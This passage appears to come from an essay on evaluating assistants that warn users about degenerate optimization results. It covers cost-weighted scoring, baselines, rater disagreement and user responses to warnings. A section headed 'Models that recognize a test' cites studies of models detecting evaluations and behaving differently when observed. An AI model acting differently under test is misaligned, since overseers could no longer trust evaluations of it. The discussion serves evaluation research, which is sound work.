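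A thousand ordinary requests would be enough to estimate f but not d. If 50 of them have degenerate optima and the model catches 45, d could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The rejected optima among the pairs can narrow that range if they resemble the ones that come up naturally.

### Scoring by cost

Warnings may be well worth reading even if only a third of them are right. The table compares four models on the 1,000 requests, using the help desk's figure of 95.5 minutes saved by each good warning. The last three columns give the net minutes saved under three assumptions about how many minutes a false alarm wastes.

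| Model | Correct warnings | False alarms | 1.7 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always warns | 50 | 950 | 3,160 | −2,540 | −9,475 |
| Eager | 45 | 95 | 4,136 | 3,566 | 2,873 |
| Reserved | 35 | 19 | 3,310 | 3,196 | 3,058 |

The reserved model is right in 65% of its warnings, twice the eager model's share, but it is better only if a false alarm wastes more than about 12.6 minutes. So the share of correct warnings is a poor way to rank models. The ranking depends on how much time a false alarm wastes, and measuring that requires real users.

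A model's scores should also be compared with those of a simple rule. *Speak When You See It* (2026), which is about assistants that speak up while someone carries out a task, compares published systems with a rule based only on elapsed time that has the same false-alarm rate. For optimization, the rule could be to warn whenever a solution looks strange. In the earlier example, 45 degenerate optima and 95 acceptable ones looked strange, and the eager model flagged the same number of each. If it flagged those same optima, the user would gain nothing from its judgment about what people want.

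### When people disagree about an optimum

The person who wrote the request should decide whether the optimum was degenerate, but two people who write identical requests may want different things. If 100 managers write the same request and 30 of them would reject the email-only plan, no model can identify those 30 from the request.

The tester can have several other people read each request and predict the author's answer, to find out how much can be known from the request. If careful readers do no better than the model on some requests, the problem may be the requests. Their predictions would also show which authors' reasons could be guessed and which depended on private facts.

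A 30% chance of rejection is far above the help desk's threshold for warning, so the scorer should count a warning as a good decision despite the 70 acceptances.

Testing is difficult when hardly anyone objects to a plan. If 20 people accept a plan and none rejects it, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 14%, well above the threshold of 1.7%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1.7% would take about 175 acceptances in a row. Nobody will collect that many opinions on every rota, so testers would have to pool similar requests.

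### Models that recognize a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, for each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction, since a model might behave well because it is being observed or badly because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

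A model could also warn when it shouldn't or fail to warn when it should. It might warn about a request that mentions, for no obvious reason, that there's only one library in town, because that looks like a puzzle with a catch. It might give only the number for a tidy problem with three constraints, because that looks like homework.

It isn't clear how large this effect would be. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which manipulating test awareness changed safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. It cites another in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. Even so, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment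 because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Using real requests, with their typos and irrelevant details, should make the test more like ordinary use. A tester can also compare how often the model warns in the test with how often it warns on similar requests in ordinary use. If it flags 10% of acceptable plans in the test but only 3% in ordinary use, the test result isn't a reliable measure of how the model normally behaves.

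### What users do after a warning

In real use, counting how often people change their objective or constraints after a warning can mislead if it is the only measure. A manager who reads about the phones may make a better-informed decision even if they keep the plan, and one who adds phone cover might have done so without the warning.

A company could estimate how warnings affect managers' decisions by withholding a random share of them where little is at stake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 managers who see a warning change the objective, and so do 100 of 1,000 who see only the plan. The warnings then caused about 200 changes. The company could check a week later whether managers kept their changes, since a needless warning may have led some to give up a good plan. Withholding a warning about burst pipes would be wrong, but the company could still compare two wordings of it.

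The same records could provide the missing figure for the harm done by a false alarm. If users who have just dismissed a pointless warning respond less often to the next good one, the size of the drop is a measure of how quickly alert fatigue sets in. The order of warnings would have to be partly random, because otherwise the drop might occur only because impatient users get more pointless warnings.

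Users' unprompted corrections would also help show how common degenerate optima are. A user who sees an optimum and immediately adds a limit that worsens the score is doing what Dantzig did with the bouillon cubes. Counting these corrections, except those from users who were just exploring or had changed their minds, would give a rough minimum. The count would not include users who spotted the problem and went back to a spreadsheet, or those who used the plan without noticing.
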